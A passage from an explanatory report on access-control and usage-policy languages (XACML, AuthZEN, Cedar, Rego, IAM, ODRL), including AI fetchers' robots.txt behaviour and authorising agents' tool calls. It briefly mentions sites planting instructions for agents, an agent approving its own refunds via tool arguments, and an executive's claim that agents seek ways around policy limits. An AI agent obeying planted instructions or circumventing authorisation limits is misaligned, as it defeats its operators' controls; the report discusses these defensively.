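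To study the three companies' fetchers, Chen, Canini and colleagues (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026) set up web pages with unique codes, asked each company's model about them, and examined their own server logs between September and November 2026. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested it, a change from the 2025 experiment, when ChatGPT-User was still on the list of bots that had promised to obey it. The team also found no robots.txt request from xAI's fetcher, which presented itself as an ordinary browser and used 7,774 addresses across some 1,260 networks. The test sites allowed all crawlers everywhere, so the study doesn't show whether a fetcher that reads the file would obey a ban, but one that never reads it has no way to follow it.

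There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's view. Browsers have never had to consult robots.txt, and if a person may open a page, it seems odd to forbid her assistant to open it for her. For someone who can't easily use a screen, the assistant may be the only practical way to access the page. But the assistant rewrites the page, and the user may never see the site's advertisements. One question can also trigger 10 to 40 fetches, according to earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite.

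Their own results raise a stronger objection to the argument that a fetcher merely stands in for one person. All three companies kept the pages they had fetched and used them to answer questions from other accounts, sometimes for a day or more. A browser doesn't store pages for other people to use. A fetcher that does is doing part of a search engine's job, so the argument applies only to the first answer.

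### New files for AI

The IETF set up a working group in January 2025 to give publishers a standard way to express preferences about AI. As IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) recounts, the group expected to finish that September, but its final call for comments brought a response it had not anticipated. It failed to reach consensus and began removing contentious terms. The August 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has only two categories left. A publisher that accepts search engines but not AI training would write:

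`train-ai=n, search=y`

The draft carries a warning that it does not reflect the group's consensus, and it lets recipients disregard the preferences. If two statements conflict, the prohibition applies. If a publisher states no preference, the preference is "unknown", and the draft sets no default. As with P3P, software must ignore labels it doesn't recognise, but here an invented label results in an unknown preference rather than making the policy appear acceptable.

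The vocabulary defines training as changing a model's learned parameters, and its definition of search excludes generating summaries, so neither category covers an agent that reads a page to answer its user's question. The vocabulary has become very simple because the group dropped what it couldn't agree on, and publishers can't yet use it to settle the dispute over pages fetched on users' behalf.

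Marro and colleagues propose a file for what agents do on a page, not just what they read. With agent-permissions.json, a site could let an agent click its "Post" button up to ten times an hour:

`{"verb": "click_element", "selector": "#post", "allowed": true, "modifiers": {"rate_limit": {"max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600}}}`

The software that operates the agent's browser can check such a rule before each click and block any click that breaks it, so the agent's developer can enforce the site's declared policy. The file can also hold guidelines in ordinary English, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users. Those go to the model, which may not follow them, and a malicious site could use the same space to plant instructions. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the text as untrusted.

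Their proposal includes no penalty. They expect developers to support the file because agents that respect it should be blocked less often, and they think it will appeal more to shops and booking services than to sites that depend on advertising. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that one large network now blocks agents by default from pages with advertisements on newly registered sites. But a site can exempt well-behaved agents only if it can recognise them, and it can't recognise a fetcher like xAI's, which looks like thousands of ordinary browsers. Engineers at the IETF are working on cryptographic signatures that would let an agent prove who operates it.

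## What became of XACML?

Unlike P3P and the later web signals, XACML is a language for policies that systems enforce. OASIS approved it in February 2003. A draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), describes the problem such a language should solve. The personnel, legal and finance departments of a large company each manage part of its security policy, and mail servers, websites and remote-access systems each enforce it through their own settings. Changing the policy is expensive and unreliable because staff have to configure every system separately, and nobody can see the whole policy in one place. A common language could let the company manage all of it together.

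### The parts of the language

An XACML request is a set of named values, called attributes, typically in four categories. When the shop's agent tries to issue a refund, the subject is the agent, the resource is the order, the action is a refund of a certain amount, and the environment includes the date and time.

A rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny, and usually a target and a condition that limit the requests it applies to. Rules make up a policy, and policies make up a policy set, which can be part of a larger policy set. *The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011) gives the example of a national health service whose policy set contains a policy set for each hospital. A hospital's policy set includes a policy on patients, with a rule that only the patient concerned can read her record. Every policy and policy set names a combining algorithm, XACML's term for a conflict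 rule.

An XACML request results in one of four decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if no rule covers the request, or Indeterminate if an error prevents evaluation.

A decision can come with obligations, such as recording the refund in a log. In XACML, an obligation binds the enforcement point, which must not allow a permitted action unless it understands the obligation and can carry it out. OASIS defined no standard obligations, so policy writers and the people who run the enforcement points have to agree on what each one means. The shop's rule 4, on reporting leaks, is a different kind of obligation because it binds the agent long after any decision.

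### One refund, from request to answer

Suppose the agent wants to refund 350 dollars, which under rule 2 requires a manager's prior approval.

1. The shop's administrators have already written the policy and made it available to the decision point.
2. The agent calls the refund tool, and an enforcement point in front of the tool holds the call.
3. A translator, which OASIS calls the context handler, converts the call into XACML's standard format and sends it to the decision point.
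4. The decision point needs to know whether a manager has approved the refund. The context handler gets this from an attribute source, in this case the shop's approvals database.
5. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns a decision, along with any obligations.
6. The enforcement point carries out the obligations and runs or refuses the refund.

The translation step lets a mail server and a payments tool share a policy even if their requests look nothing alike. But the access decision then depends on several components, any of which can fail.

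### What happens when a lookup fails

An administrator could express the shop's first two rules as three XACML rules:

| Name | Effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small refund | Permit | The amount is at most $200 and the goods are unopened |
| Approved refund | Permit | The amount is over $200 and a manager has approved it |
| Unapproved refund | Deny | The amount is over $200 and no manager has approved it |

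Suppose the policy combines them with deny-overrides, the algorithm for cases in which a prohibition should prevail. The algorithm needs a way to handle rules that fail because of an error. In XACML 3.0, the decision point keeps track of what a failed rule could have returned. Indeterminate{P} means that it could have permitted the request but not denied it, and Indeterminate{D} means the reverse. A whole policy can also return Indeterminate{DP}, which means that it could have done either. Deny-overrides then works as follows:

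1. If any result is Deny, the answer is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any result is Indeterminate{DP}, the answer is Indeterminate{DP}.
3. Otherwise, if one result is Indeterminate{D} and another is Permit or Indeterminate{P}, the answer is Indeterminate{DP}.
4. Otherwise, if any result is Indeterminate{D}, the answer is Indeterminate{D}.
5. Otherwise, if any result is Permit, the answer is Permit.
6. Otherwise, if any result is Indeterminate{P}, the answer is Indeterminate{P}.
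7. Otherwise, the answer is NotApplicable.

An error in a Permit rule therefore makes no difference if another rule has permitted the request. An error in a Deny rule does, because that rule might have overridden the permission. These are the results for five refunds:

| Refund | Small refund | Approved refund | Unapproved refund | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150, unopened | Permit | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Permit |
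| $150, opened | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable |
| $350, approved | NotApplicable | Permit | NotApplicable | Permit |
| $350, not approved | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Deny | Deny |
| $350, lookup fails | NotApplicable | Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{DP} |

Ramli and colleagues express such results as pairs of numbers (*d*, *p*), with *d* for denial and *p* for permission. Each number is 1 if the effect applies, ½ if an error leaves it open, and 0 if it doesn't apply. Deny-overrides combines results by taking the largest *d* and the largest *p*. If the largest *d* is 1, the answer is Deny. If the largest *d* is ½ and the largest *p* is at least ½, the answer is Indeterminate{DP}. Otherwise the answer is the pair of maxima. For the failed lookup, the pairs are (0, 0), (0, ½) and (½, 0), so the maxima are (½, ½), or Indeterminate{DP}.

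The decision point drops the letters in brackets and returns a plain Indeterminate, so whether the customer gets her 350 dollars depends on the enforcement point. OASIS describes three types of enforcement point. A deny-biased one allows an action only if the decision is Permit, so it refuses the refund. A permit-biased one refuses an action only if the decision is Deny, so it pays the refund, even though a manager may not have approved it. OASIS leaves the behaviour of the third type, "base", undefined. The same problem arises with the opened 150-dollar blender, where the decision is NotApplicable. XACML has a precise rule for conflicts here, but the default is set outside the policy, in a component that the policy's author may not control.

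Authors can avoid this by putting the policy inside a policy set that uses the deny-unless-permit algorithm. The set then returns Permit if anything inside it does and Deny otherwise, even if there are errors. In an older version of deny-overrides, a policy set treated any failed policy as a denial. A company that switches to the current version without checking its enforcement points could find that some of its refusals have become Indeterminate.

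A lookup can also return nothing without causing an error. If the database has no entry for the refund, XACML by default treats the approval as an empty collection of values, and reports an error only if the author has marked the attribute as required. The result then depends on how the author phrased the denial. A rule that denies refunds whose approval is not "yes" will deny this one, but a rule that denies refunds whose approval is "no" will return NotApplicable. An administrator could easily think the two rules meant the same thing.

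Ramli and colleagues complain that OASIS defined XACML's semantics in English, which leads to ambiguity and misinterpretation. They also found that two earlier formalisations sometimes gave different answers from the standard. The standard's text on obligations shows how misinterpretation can happen. In the background chapter, OASIS requires enforcement points to deny access unless they can carry out every obligation. In a later chapter, it tells them to enforce a denial "only if" they can carry out its obligations. Read literally, the later rule could let a forbidden refund through if the denial had to be logged and the log was down.

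### The argument over XACML's death

In May 2013, a few months after version 3.0 became a standard, the market research firm Forrester said XACML was "largely dead". Other analysts objected, and The Register's *Analysts brawl over 'death' of markup language* asked whether any readers used XACML, which the site had mentioned only once before.

Forrester gave seven reasons, and only one was clearly a fault of the language. When an application refused a request, customers found it hard to learn why, because the decision point returned its decision to the enforcement point without the reasons for it. A policy author can attach advice that explains the decision, but XACML doesn't require it.

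XACML's other obvious fault is verbosity, which Forrester didn't list. The first example in the standard, a policy that lets anyone with a company email address do anything, takes more than 20 lines of XML. To refer to the person making a request, a policy author has to write `urn:oasis:names:tc:xacml:1.0:subject-category:access-subject`.

Most of Forrester's other reasons were about how hard XACML was to deploy. There was no software library for building enforcement points, and connecting Microsoft's SharePoint to an outside decision point was "a nightmare". Companies would have to rebuild their applications to consult a decision point, and nobody fully understood the access rules in some mainframe programs. Many large companies had already written their own authorisation software. Forrester also thought that XACML assumed a company managed all its users centrally, and that using a decision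 point over a long-distance network link was impractical for cloud services. Finally, developers preferred OAuth, a simpler standard for giving an application limited access to an account, even though it couldn't do everything XACML did.

A Gartner analyst replied in *anyone can kill off a protocol* that Forrester had offered no alternative and had confused XACML with the practice of moving access decisions out of applications. Companies had moved those decisions out for decades, as with IBM's RACF on mainframes, and would continue with or without XACML. The analyst also pointed out that suppliers were offering more ready-made enforcement points and had begun translating XACML into the policy languages of existing products such as Windows.

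KuppingerCole, another analyst firm, agreed that the change was a "long journey", because it required new application code and new habits among developers. But any system with a separate decision point would require both. KuppingerCole thought a standard made the effort more worthwhile, since a company that built its applications around one supplier's interface could be stuck with it for 30 or 40 years.

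Neither Forrester nor Gartner counted deployments, so their posts don't settle how widely companies used XACML. On the causes, Gartner's distinction is persuasive, because a shorter notation wouldn't have spared anyone the work of rebuilding applications. The Abbreviated Language for Authorization (ALFA) has offered such a notation since 2012, and according to *Prezta* (2026), existing tools can compile it directly to XACML. Yet Brossard still complained in *Abbreviated Language For Authorization 2.0* (2025) that application developers had to handle authorisation themselves, which led to opaque and brittle systems.

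### The language since then

XACML is still an official standard. In April 2024, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, published *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1*. Its table of contents follows the OASIS text almost heading for heading and still lists the outdated algorithms.

OASIS is attempting a more thorough revision. OASIS's *Help Guide the Next Generation of XACML* gives the committee's aims as simplifying the language and ending its dependence on XML. The committee published two drafts on 18 February 2026. One defines ACAL, a policy language with no syntax of its own, so authors can write policies in JSON and other formats as well as XML. The other, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), reduces XACML to the XML version of ACAL. The drafts merge policies and policy sets into one concept and let authors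 define short names for the long identifiers, but keep the four decisions and the main combining algorithms.

OASIS's *Minutes for 17 February 2026 TC Meeting* (2026) list only three voting members on the committee behind this work, all of them present. OASIS's *Minutes 11 December 2025 TC Meeting* (2025) record that two members attended and decided to leave the order of processing for Indeterminate results to each implementation. Three people can maintain a specification, but such a small committee suggests that few companies think they have much at stake in it.

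Brossard, who works for the authorisation company Axiomatics, and two colleagues tried to take ALFA to the IETF instead. According to IETF (2024) minutes, when a participant asked why they didn't go to OASIS, the presenter, Theo Dimitrakos, said that in his personal view OASIS might make the language too complex, while the IETF would keep it lightweight. The IETF declined their request for a two-hour session on ALFA 2.0, and last updated its record of the request in September 2025.

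XACML's conflict rule is more widely used than its syntax. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for monitoring agents, uses a much shorter version of deny-overrides. It denies an action if any matching rule denies it, allows the action if at least one rule allows it and none denies it, and otherwise applies the default set in the policy. If that default is to deny, Tether would deny the refund for the opened blender regardless of the enforcement point's bias.

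### AuthZEN standardises the question

The AuthZEN working group of the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, instead standardised the messages between the enforcement point and the decision point and left the choice of policy language open. The foundation's members approved the resulting Authorization API in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026).

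The shop's enforcement point could ask about a refund like this:

```
{
  "subject": {"type": "agent", "id": "returns-agent"},
  "action": {"name": "refund", "properties": {"amount": 350}},
  "resource": {"type": "order", "id": "1187"}
}
```

A refusal can be as short as `{"decision": false}`. The categories are essentially XACML's, with "context" in place of "environment", and *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale) credits XACML as a source for the two roles. The decision point can use XACML, ALFA or a newer language such as Cedar or Rego, and the shop can replace it without rewriting its applications. In 2025, twelve years after its analyst defended XACML, Gartner recommended "standards like AuthZEN" as protection against being tied to one supplier, according to the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN shows enterprise readiness at Gartner IAM Summit*.

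AuthZEN partly fixes the problem of unexplained denials. A response can include one reason for administrators, such as the number of the policy that the request failed, and another for users. But reasons are optional and have no standard format.

Obligations are also optional in AuthZEN, and weaker than in XACML. If an enforcement point receives a permission with an obligation it doesn't understand, it must not go ahead under XACML, but under AuthZEN it "MAY" reject the permission. If the shop permits a refund only if somebody logs it, an AuthZEN enforcement point could pay it without logging anything.

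AuthZEN also has no equivalent of Indeterminate. Olivier, a co-chair of the working group, says that a denial never arrives as an error code and that a malformed request never produces a denial. This separates technical faults from refusals, but when an enforcement point sends several questions at once, the specification lets the decision point report any failure as `false`, with or without a reason. An XACML engine behind an AuthZEN interface has to reduce four decisions to two answers, and *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) warns against silently treating NotApplicable and Indeterminate as ordinary denials. A refund that the manager refused and one that failed because the database was down call for different responses, even if the shop should pay neither.

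### Agents and tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for software to list the tools it offers and accept calls to them. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), known as COAZ, proposes a way to turn each call into an AuthZEN question. The software that offers a tool publishes a mapping from the tool's arguments to the question's subject, action, resource and context. The enforcement point is either that software or a gateway between it and the agent.

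In COAZ's example, an agent calls a tool named `get_customer` with a customer number and a case number. The enforcement point takes both numbers from the call and the identities of the user and the agent from a digitally signed access token. It then queries the decision point to find out whether this agent, acting for this user, may see this customer's record. If the answer is no, the enforcement point must not run the tool. COAZ also forbids running the tool if the enforcement point can't construct the query or reach the decision point, whereas XACML left the outcome of such failures to the choice of enforcement point.

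The source of each value matters because the model writes the arguments to each tool call. If the shop's refund tool had an `approved` argument and the policy relied on it, the agent could approve its own refunds. The approval has to come from the database or another source the agent can't write to. AuthZEN doesn't check where values come from, since it is designed on the assumption that the values sent to the decision point are trustworthy.

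A gateway also eases the problem that troubled Forrester's customers, because the shop can check refunds there without rebuilding its payments software. *AuthZEN API (Experimental)*, documentation for the authorisation engine OpenFGA, recommends AuthZEN for this kind of gateway but OpenFGA's own interface for ordinary applications. Tulshibagwale and Olivier caution that no AuthZEN check takes place unless an enforcement point on the call's path uses the mapping. Their first draft required each tool to declare that it supported COAZ. The version they announced in July 2026 in *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) is still a draft, but it adds a default mapping for every type of MCP request, so that an enforcement point can check tools that declare nothing.

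A second draft profile covers almost exactly the case in the shop's rule 2. OpenID Foundation (2026) describes an agent that attempts a payment above a set limit. The decision point responds that the payment needs approval, rather than simply refusing it, and the agent keeps a reference to the pending request so that it can resume later. Once a manager approves, the decision point evaluates the policy again, and the payment goes ahead only if the policy now permits it. An executive at the identity company Okta, quoted in the announcement, says that agents which reach a policy limit today look for increasingly complex ways around it. The profile would give them a legitimate next step when they lack only a manager's approval, which is more useful than a plain Deny.

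## What did later access-control languages do differently?

Before a company could use XACML, it had to rebuild its applications to consult a decision point. Amazon avoided that problem in its cloud because it built both the services and the policy language that controls them. When a customer's program tries to read a file or start a server on AWS, a system named Identity and Access Management (IAM) first checks the request against the customer's policies. This IAM statement lets a program read the files in one storage area, or "bucket":

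`{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject", "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::returns-photos/*"}`

Every application on AWS needs such policies, as Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *IAM Policy Autopilot*, point out, so IAM gained its users along with the cloud. AWS's engine evaluates policies trillions of times a day, according to Rungta (2024), in *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!*

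Two open-source languages have spread beyond AWS. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose decision point. *RegoMender* (2026) draws on 2,847 repositories with actively maintained Rego policies on the code-hosting site GitHub, and *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) lists Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers, among the software that works with OPA. AWS released the other language, Cedar, as open source in 2023. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports about 1.17 million downloads, but downloads are a poor measure of how many people write policies. MongoDB's numbers are a better guide to Cedar's use. Over 1,562 organisations use Cedar policies to restrict what their staff can do on MongoDB's database service, according to AWS's *Decoupling Authorization at Scale*, though the service has tens of thousands of customers.

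Cedar is younger than OPA. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source cloud software, accepted Cedar at its entry level, "Sandbox", in October 2025. OPA has already "graduated" (InfoQ, *Cedar Joins CNCF Sandbox*, 2026).

### How Cedar reaches a decision

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids. It specifies who may act (the principal), the action and the resource, and it can add conditions. The shop's first two rules could look like this:

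```
// Rule 1: small refunds for unopened goods
permit(
  principal == Agent::"returns-agent",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
) when { context.amount <= 200 && resource.unopened };

// Rule 2: larger refunds that a manager has approved
permit(
  principal == Agent::"returns-agent",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
) when { context.amount > 200 && resource.refundApproved };
```

The resource is the customer's order. Cedar doesn't store earlier requests, so the program that calls it must look up the manager's approval and supply it as a fact about the order. An approval for one customer's order therefore can't count towards another's, a possibility the shop's rule left open.

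Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does, so the shop refunds an unopened 150-dollar blender but not an opened one. Unlike XACML, Cedar never leaves the enforcement point to decide whether to allow a request. If the shop later adds a policy that forbids refunds on orders under investigation, no permit can override it, regardless of who wrote the permit or when they added it.

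The order of Cedar policies doesn't matter because no policy can change data that another reads. Cedar also has no general loops, so every evaluation finishes. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* says that IAM already had the same deny-by-default rule and conflict rule, and that the order of its policies didn't matter either.

Cedar handles errors less cautiously. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy if a fact it needs is missing. This is safe for the two permits above. If the approval record for a 350-dollar refund is missing, Cedar ignores the second permit and denies the refund. But if the shop had instead permitted all refunds and forbidden those over 200 dollars without approval, Cedar would ignore the prohibition and allow the refund. A validator can catch such mistakes in advance by checking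 policies against a description of the application's data, but its guarantee holds only if the application sends data that match the description.

### Asking what a change allows

Suppose an administrator deletes the test `context.amount > 200` from the second policy because she thinks the first policy already covers small refunds, making the test redundant. Does this change allow anything new?

She could try a few refunds and compare the answers, but she might not think of the one that matters. Cedar can instead translate both versions into logical formulas and give them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Write *a* for the amount, *u* for "the goods are unopened" and *m* for "a manager has approved". For the agent's refunds, the two versions allow:

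- Before: (*a* ≤ 200 and *u*) or (*a* > 200 and *m*)
- After: (*a* ≤ 200 and *u*) or *m*

The solver looks for a refund that satisfies the formula for the new version but not the one for the old. It could return *a* = 150, *u* = false, *m* = true, the opened blender with a manager's approval. The shop may be willing to pay that refund, but it never said so in its rules, so someone now has to decide whether to allow it. The solver could also return a refund of minus 40 dollars, since neither version requires the amount to be positive. That would reveal a second gap that the administrator wasn't looking for.

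AWS gives a subtler example in *Introducing Cedar Analysis*. A photo-sharing site has a single policy that lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into two permit policies and a forbid policy that blocks access to private files. The analysis tool reports that the new version, which looks equivalent, allows less because owners can no longer see their own private photos. In Cedar, a forbid policy always overrides a permit, so the developer has to write any exception into the forbid policy or, as AWS does here, restrict the permit instead.

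Cedar's restrictions make this kind of analysis possible. Because order doesn't matter and the conflict rule is fixed, a set of policies reduces to one formula, which is true when at least one permit applies and no forbid does. Cedar also has no loops, so each policy becomes a formula of limited size.

Groups were harder to handle. Cedar lets teams belong to larger teams, but no team can contain itself, even indirectly. Without this rule, a solver might report a problem that could arise only if two teams contained each other. Stating the rule for every possible team would make the analysis undecidable, meaning that no method is guaranteed to reach an answer. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Cedar*. Because a Cedar policy can refer to only a limited number of users and teams, their translator states the rule only for those.

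As a result, if the solver finds no difference between two sets of policies, there is none, and if it reports one, there is a real request that the two sets would decide differently. Cutler and colleagues proved this on paper, and AWS later proved it in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The guarantee doesn't cover the facts that an application supplies, so the solver can't detect when the shop's software attaches an approval to the wrong order.

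### Rego's opposite choice

In Rego, the shop's first rule might look like this:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "refund"
    input.amount <= 200
    input.unopened
}
```

The word `allow` has no special meaning in Rego. The language has no built-in permissions or prohibitions, so each author has to define them, along with the default and the rule for resolving conflicts. Without the first line, Rego would return no result for the opened blender, and the calling program would need its own rule for handling that.

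In return, policy authors can express much more in Rego. Suppose the shop limits each customer to 1,000 dollars in refunds a month. A Rego policy can add up a list of past refunds. Cedar can't, so the calling program would have to calculate the total and send it. *Policy as Code, Policy as Type* (2025) describes Rego as close to a general-purpose programming language, deliberately weakened so that every query finishes.

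Rego's expressive power makes its policies harder to analyse. Rego derives from Datalog, a logic programming language, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues conclude that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build. They add that evaluating a policy can take exponential time in the worst case, and that a small change to the policy can slow evaluation unexpectedly. According to *RegoMender*, developers still repair Rego policies largely through expert debugging or by asking a language model for help.

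Cedar, however, leaves the difficult calculation to the application, where the solver can't check it and a person reading the policy can't see it. A Rego author can keep the whole monthly limit in one place but has to rely on tests to check it. Rego's extra power helps little with rules like the shop's first two, which only compare a few facts.

### Speed and verification

Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, timed Cedar against Rego and OpenFGA on three sample applications. Cedar was 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego and 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA. The samples favoured Cedar over Rego because all three depend on groups within groups, which Cedar handles directly but a Rego policy has to trace explicitly. Rego scaled much better when the application worked out the memberships beforehand. The absolute times were also short. In the largest version of a document-sharing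 sample, a typical decision took 676 microseconds in Rego and 5 in Cedar, a difference that wouldn't matter in many applications.

Comparing two sets of policies with the solver took 75.1 milliseconds on average, fast enough to run whenever somebody edits a policy.

To check that Cedar itself works as intended, Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a compact model of it in Lean. They proved that the model follows Cedar's decision rules and that every evaluation finishes. The software that customers run is separate and much longer, so the team generates millions of random policies and requests and checks that the software and the model give the same answers. The team found 4 bugs through the proofs and 21 more through the random tests, including one in a third-party package that parses IP addresses.

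AWS applies similar methods to IAM, where analysis is harder because policies can contain wildcards, such as the asterisk in the bucket example, which stands for any text. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates IAM policies for a solver, which may take impractically long in the worst cases. By 2022, AWS was running a billion solver queries a day, up from about a thousand five years earlier. Some of these queries check whether a new policy would make a storage bucket public. If the solver doesn't answer in time, AWS assumes the policy would do so and blocks access.

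AWS also found that customers wouldn't write down what their policies were supposed to guarantee, so its software works out who outside a customer's account has access to what, and a person only has to confirm or reject each finding. The analysis has to cover several policies together, because an organisation-wide policy can deny what an application's own policy allows. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues later built a tool on Zelkova to handle such combinations.

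### Enforced policies that allow too much

A correct engine will still enforce a bad policy, and Content Security Policy (CSP) shows how common bad policies can be. With CSP, a website tells the browser which sources it may load scripts from, and the browser blocks the rest. This is meant to stop an attacker who has inserted text into a page from running a program there. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo et al., 2016) reports that, in an index of about 100 billion web pages, 1,680,867 hosts used CSP, and an attacker could get round 94.72% of the distinct policies. One common weakness was that sites approved entire hosts, and a single exploitable script on an approved host is enough for an attacker. Browsers enforced CSP, unlike the promises in P3P, but most of the policies didn't provide the protection that sites wanted.

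Cloud permissions have a similar problem. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs, called functions, on demand. In 47.7% of the applications, the IAM policy granted more permissions than the code appeared to need. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. In 88.6% of the applications, all the functions shared one policy. In one task manager, a function that only listed tasks also had permission to delete them.

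Ten applications were permitted to perform every action on AWS, seven of them on every resource in the account. These cases inflate the averages, so the medians are a better guide. The researchers inferred which permissions were needed from source code, which can miss some calls, and software shared on GitHub may be sloppier than companies' private software.

However, AWS's own researchers, Filieri and colleagues, describe the same habit among its customers, saying that developers attach broad policies such as "AdministratorAccess" and postpone narrowing them indefinitely. IAM has more than 20,000 actions, and a developer has to know the exact name of each one a program needs. AWS offers 1,473 ready-made policies, but on ten test applications even the best possible selection granted on average 51 times as many actions as necessary.

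Denying access by default may encourage developers to write overly broad policies. They notice at once when a policy is too narrow, because the program stops working, but they may not notice that one is too broad until an attacker gets in. Yeboah-Duako and Datta attribute the exposure of more than 700 storage buckets in the Capital One breach to a wildcard that covered every resource. A developer can use a solver to check whether a policy allows deletion, but finding out whether the program needs that permission requires examining the program itself. Filieri and colleagues built a tool that generates policies from source code. When they tried it on 12 components of a chatbot, 11 worked with the generated policies, while the developers' own policies contained 1.6 times as many actions overall.

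### The language and the platform

Every AWS customer uses IAM because AWS's services accept no other policy language. IAM's notation had little to do with its wide use, since its decision rules are roughly the same as Cedar's and it is harder to analyse. Because AWS controls the platform, it could also analyse customers' policies without first persuading each customer to install a tool, which no supplier of XACML software could do.

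Rego, OPA's policy language, shows that a language's developers don't have to own the platform it governs. OPA's developers don't control Kubernetes, but Kubernetes can send a proposed change to an outside program for approval. OPA could use that existing checkpoint, whereas XACML's customers often had to build their own.

MongoDB's experience suggests that an existing policy language with working tools can save years of work. The company wanted to let customers set limits, such as allowing databases only in certain regions. It considered creating more user roles, writing the checks into its own code and designing a policy language, which it expected to take years. Instead it built Cedar's evaluator into the system that creates databases, so customers could write policies without rebuilding anything. Cedar saved MongoDB from designing a language, but the policies have force because nobody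 can create a database on the service without going through that system.

Neither advantage ensures that customers write good policies. MongoDB's customers may find this easier than IAM's do, because they choose among a modest number of settings, such as regions and database sizes, rather than among 20,000 actions. But MongoDB's figure counts organisations with policies and doesn't measure how many mistakes those policies contain.

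## Why is ODRL hard to enforce?

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is for terms that still apply after someone else has a copy of the owner's song, photograph or dataset, whereas Cedar and IAM policies control what happens inside the policy owner's own system. Work on ODRL began in 2000, during the disputes over software that restricts copying, which Iannella (2026) calls the "DRM Wars" in *A Future Path for ODRL*. W3C made version 2.2 an official standard in 2018. Cimmino and Fornara (2025) point out in *Improving ODRL 2.2* that the standard supplies a structured vocabulary but nothing on how to enforce policies written in it.

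### A two-euro licence

Each permission, prohibition or duty in an ODRL policy names an action and usually an asset (the thing the action affects), an assigner who sets the terms and an assignee who must follow them. A constraint limits when the whole rule applies. A refinement narrows one part of the rule, such as changing "print" to "print at no more than 1,200 dots per inch". A policy can also have a setting for resolving conflicts between its rules. Industries can define extra terms in an add-on vocabulary called a profile.

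W3C's draft on the software that evaluates ODRL policies includes a licence for a song that costs five euros. With a price of two euros and shorter names, it looks like this:

```
{
  "@context": "http://www.w3.org/ns/odrl.jsonld",
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "uid": "http://example.com/licence",
  "permission": [{
    "action": "play",
    "target": "http://example.com/song.mp3",
    "assigner": "http://example.com/label",
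    "assignee": "http://example.com/billie",
    "duty": [{
      "action": [{
        "rdf:value": {"@id": "odrl:compensate"},
        "refinement": [{
          "leftOperand": "payAmount",
          "unit": "http://dbpedia.org/resource/Euro",
          "operator": "eq",
          "rightOperand": {"@type": "xsd:decimal", "@value": "2.00"}
        }]
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

In plain words, the record label lets Billie play the song once somebody has paid the label two euros. The duty doesn't specify who must pay, and W3C's draft explains that a company might pay for its employees.

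Even this short licence has some odd results. The operator `eq` means "equal to", so a customer who pays three euros hasn't met the condition, and neither has one who pays one euro twice. The payment also doesn't have to mention the licence, so if Billie once paid the label two euros for a different song, that payment could count. W3C's draft suggests that a profile could add a reference from the payment to the rule.

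### What the licence leaves open

*Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2* (Bonatti, Fornara and Harth, 2026) lists seven questions that the standard doesn't settle, and most of them come up in Billie's licence.

Suppose an ODRL policy lets a user play a song on the condition that she pays two euros. She pays on Monday and plays the song on Monday and Tuesday. The payment could work like registering on a website, where once is enough for good, or like pay-per-view, where she owes another two euros for Tuesday. Both arrangements are common, but a policy author can't specify in ODRL which one applies.

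The same problem arises if the licence covers Billie and her brother and the duty names them both. ODRL has no way to specify whether they must make one payment together, either of them can pay for both, or each owes two euros.

Conditions on a duty are worse. Add the condition "Sunday" to the duty to pay, and it could mean any of these:

| What "Sunday" means | Pays Wednesday, plays Sunday | Pays Sunday, plays Tuesday | Plays Tuesday, never pays |
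|---|---|---|---|
| Billie may play the song only on Sundays, after paying | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Billie must make the payment on a Sunday | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Playing costs money only on Sundays | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

W3C's draft adopts the last meaning, so Billie can listen free on Tuesdays. The standard's text suggests a different meaning, since it says a duty is fulfilled only if its constraints are satisfied. Bonatti and colleagues are also inconsistent, since their 2025 formal definition tests the day of the payment, but their 2026 summary of it tests the day of the play.

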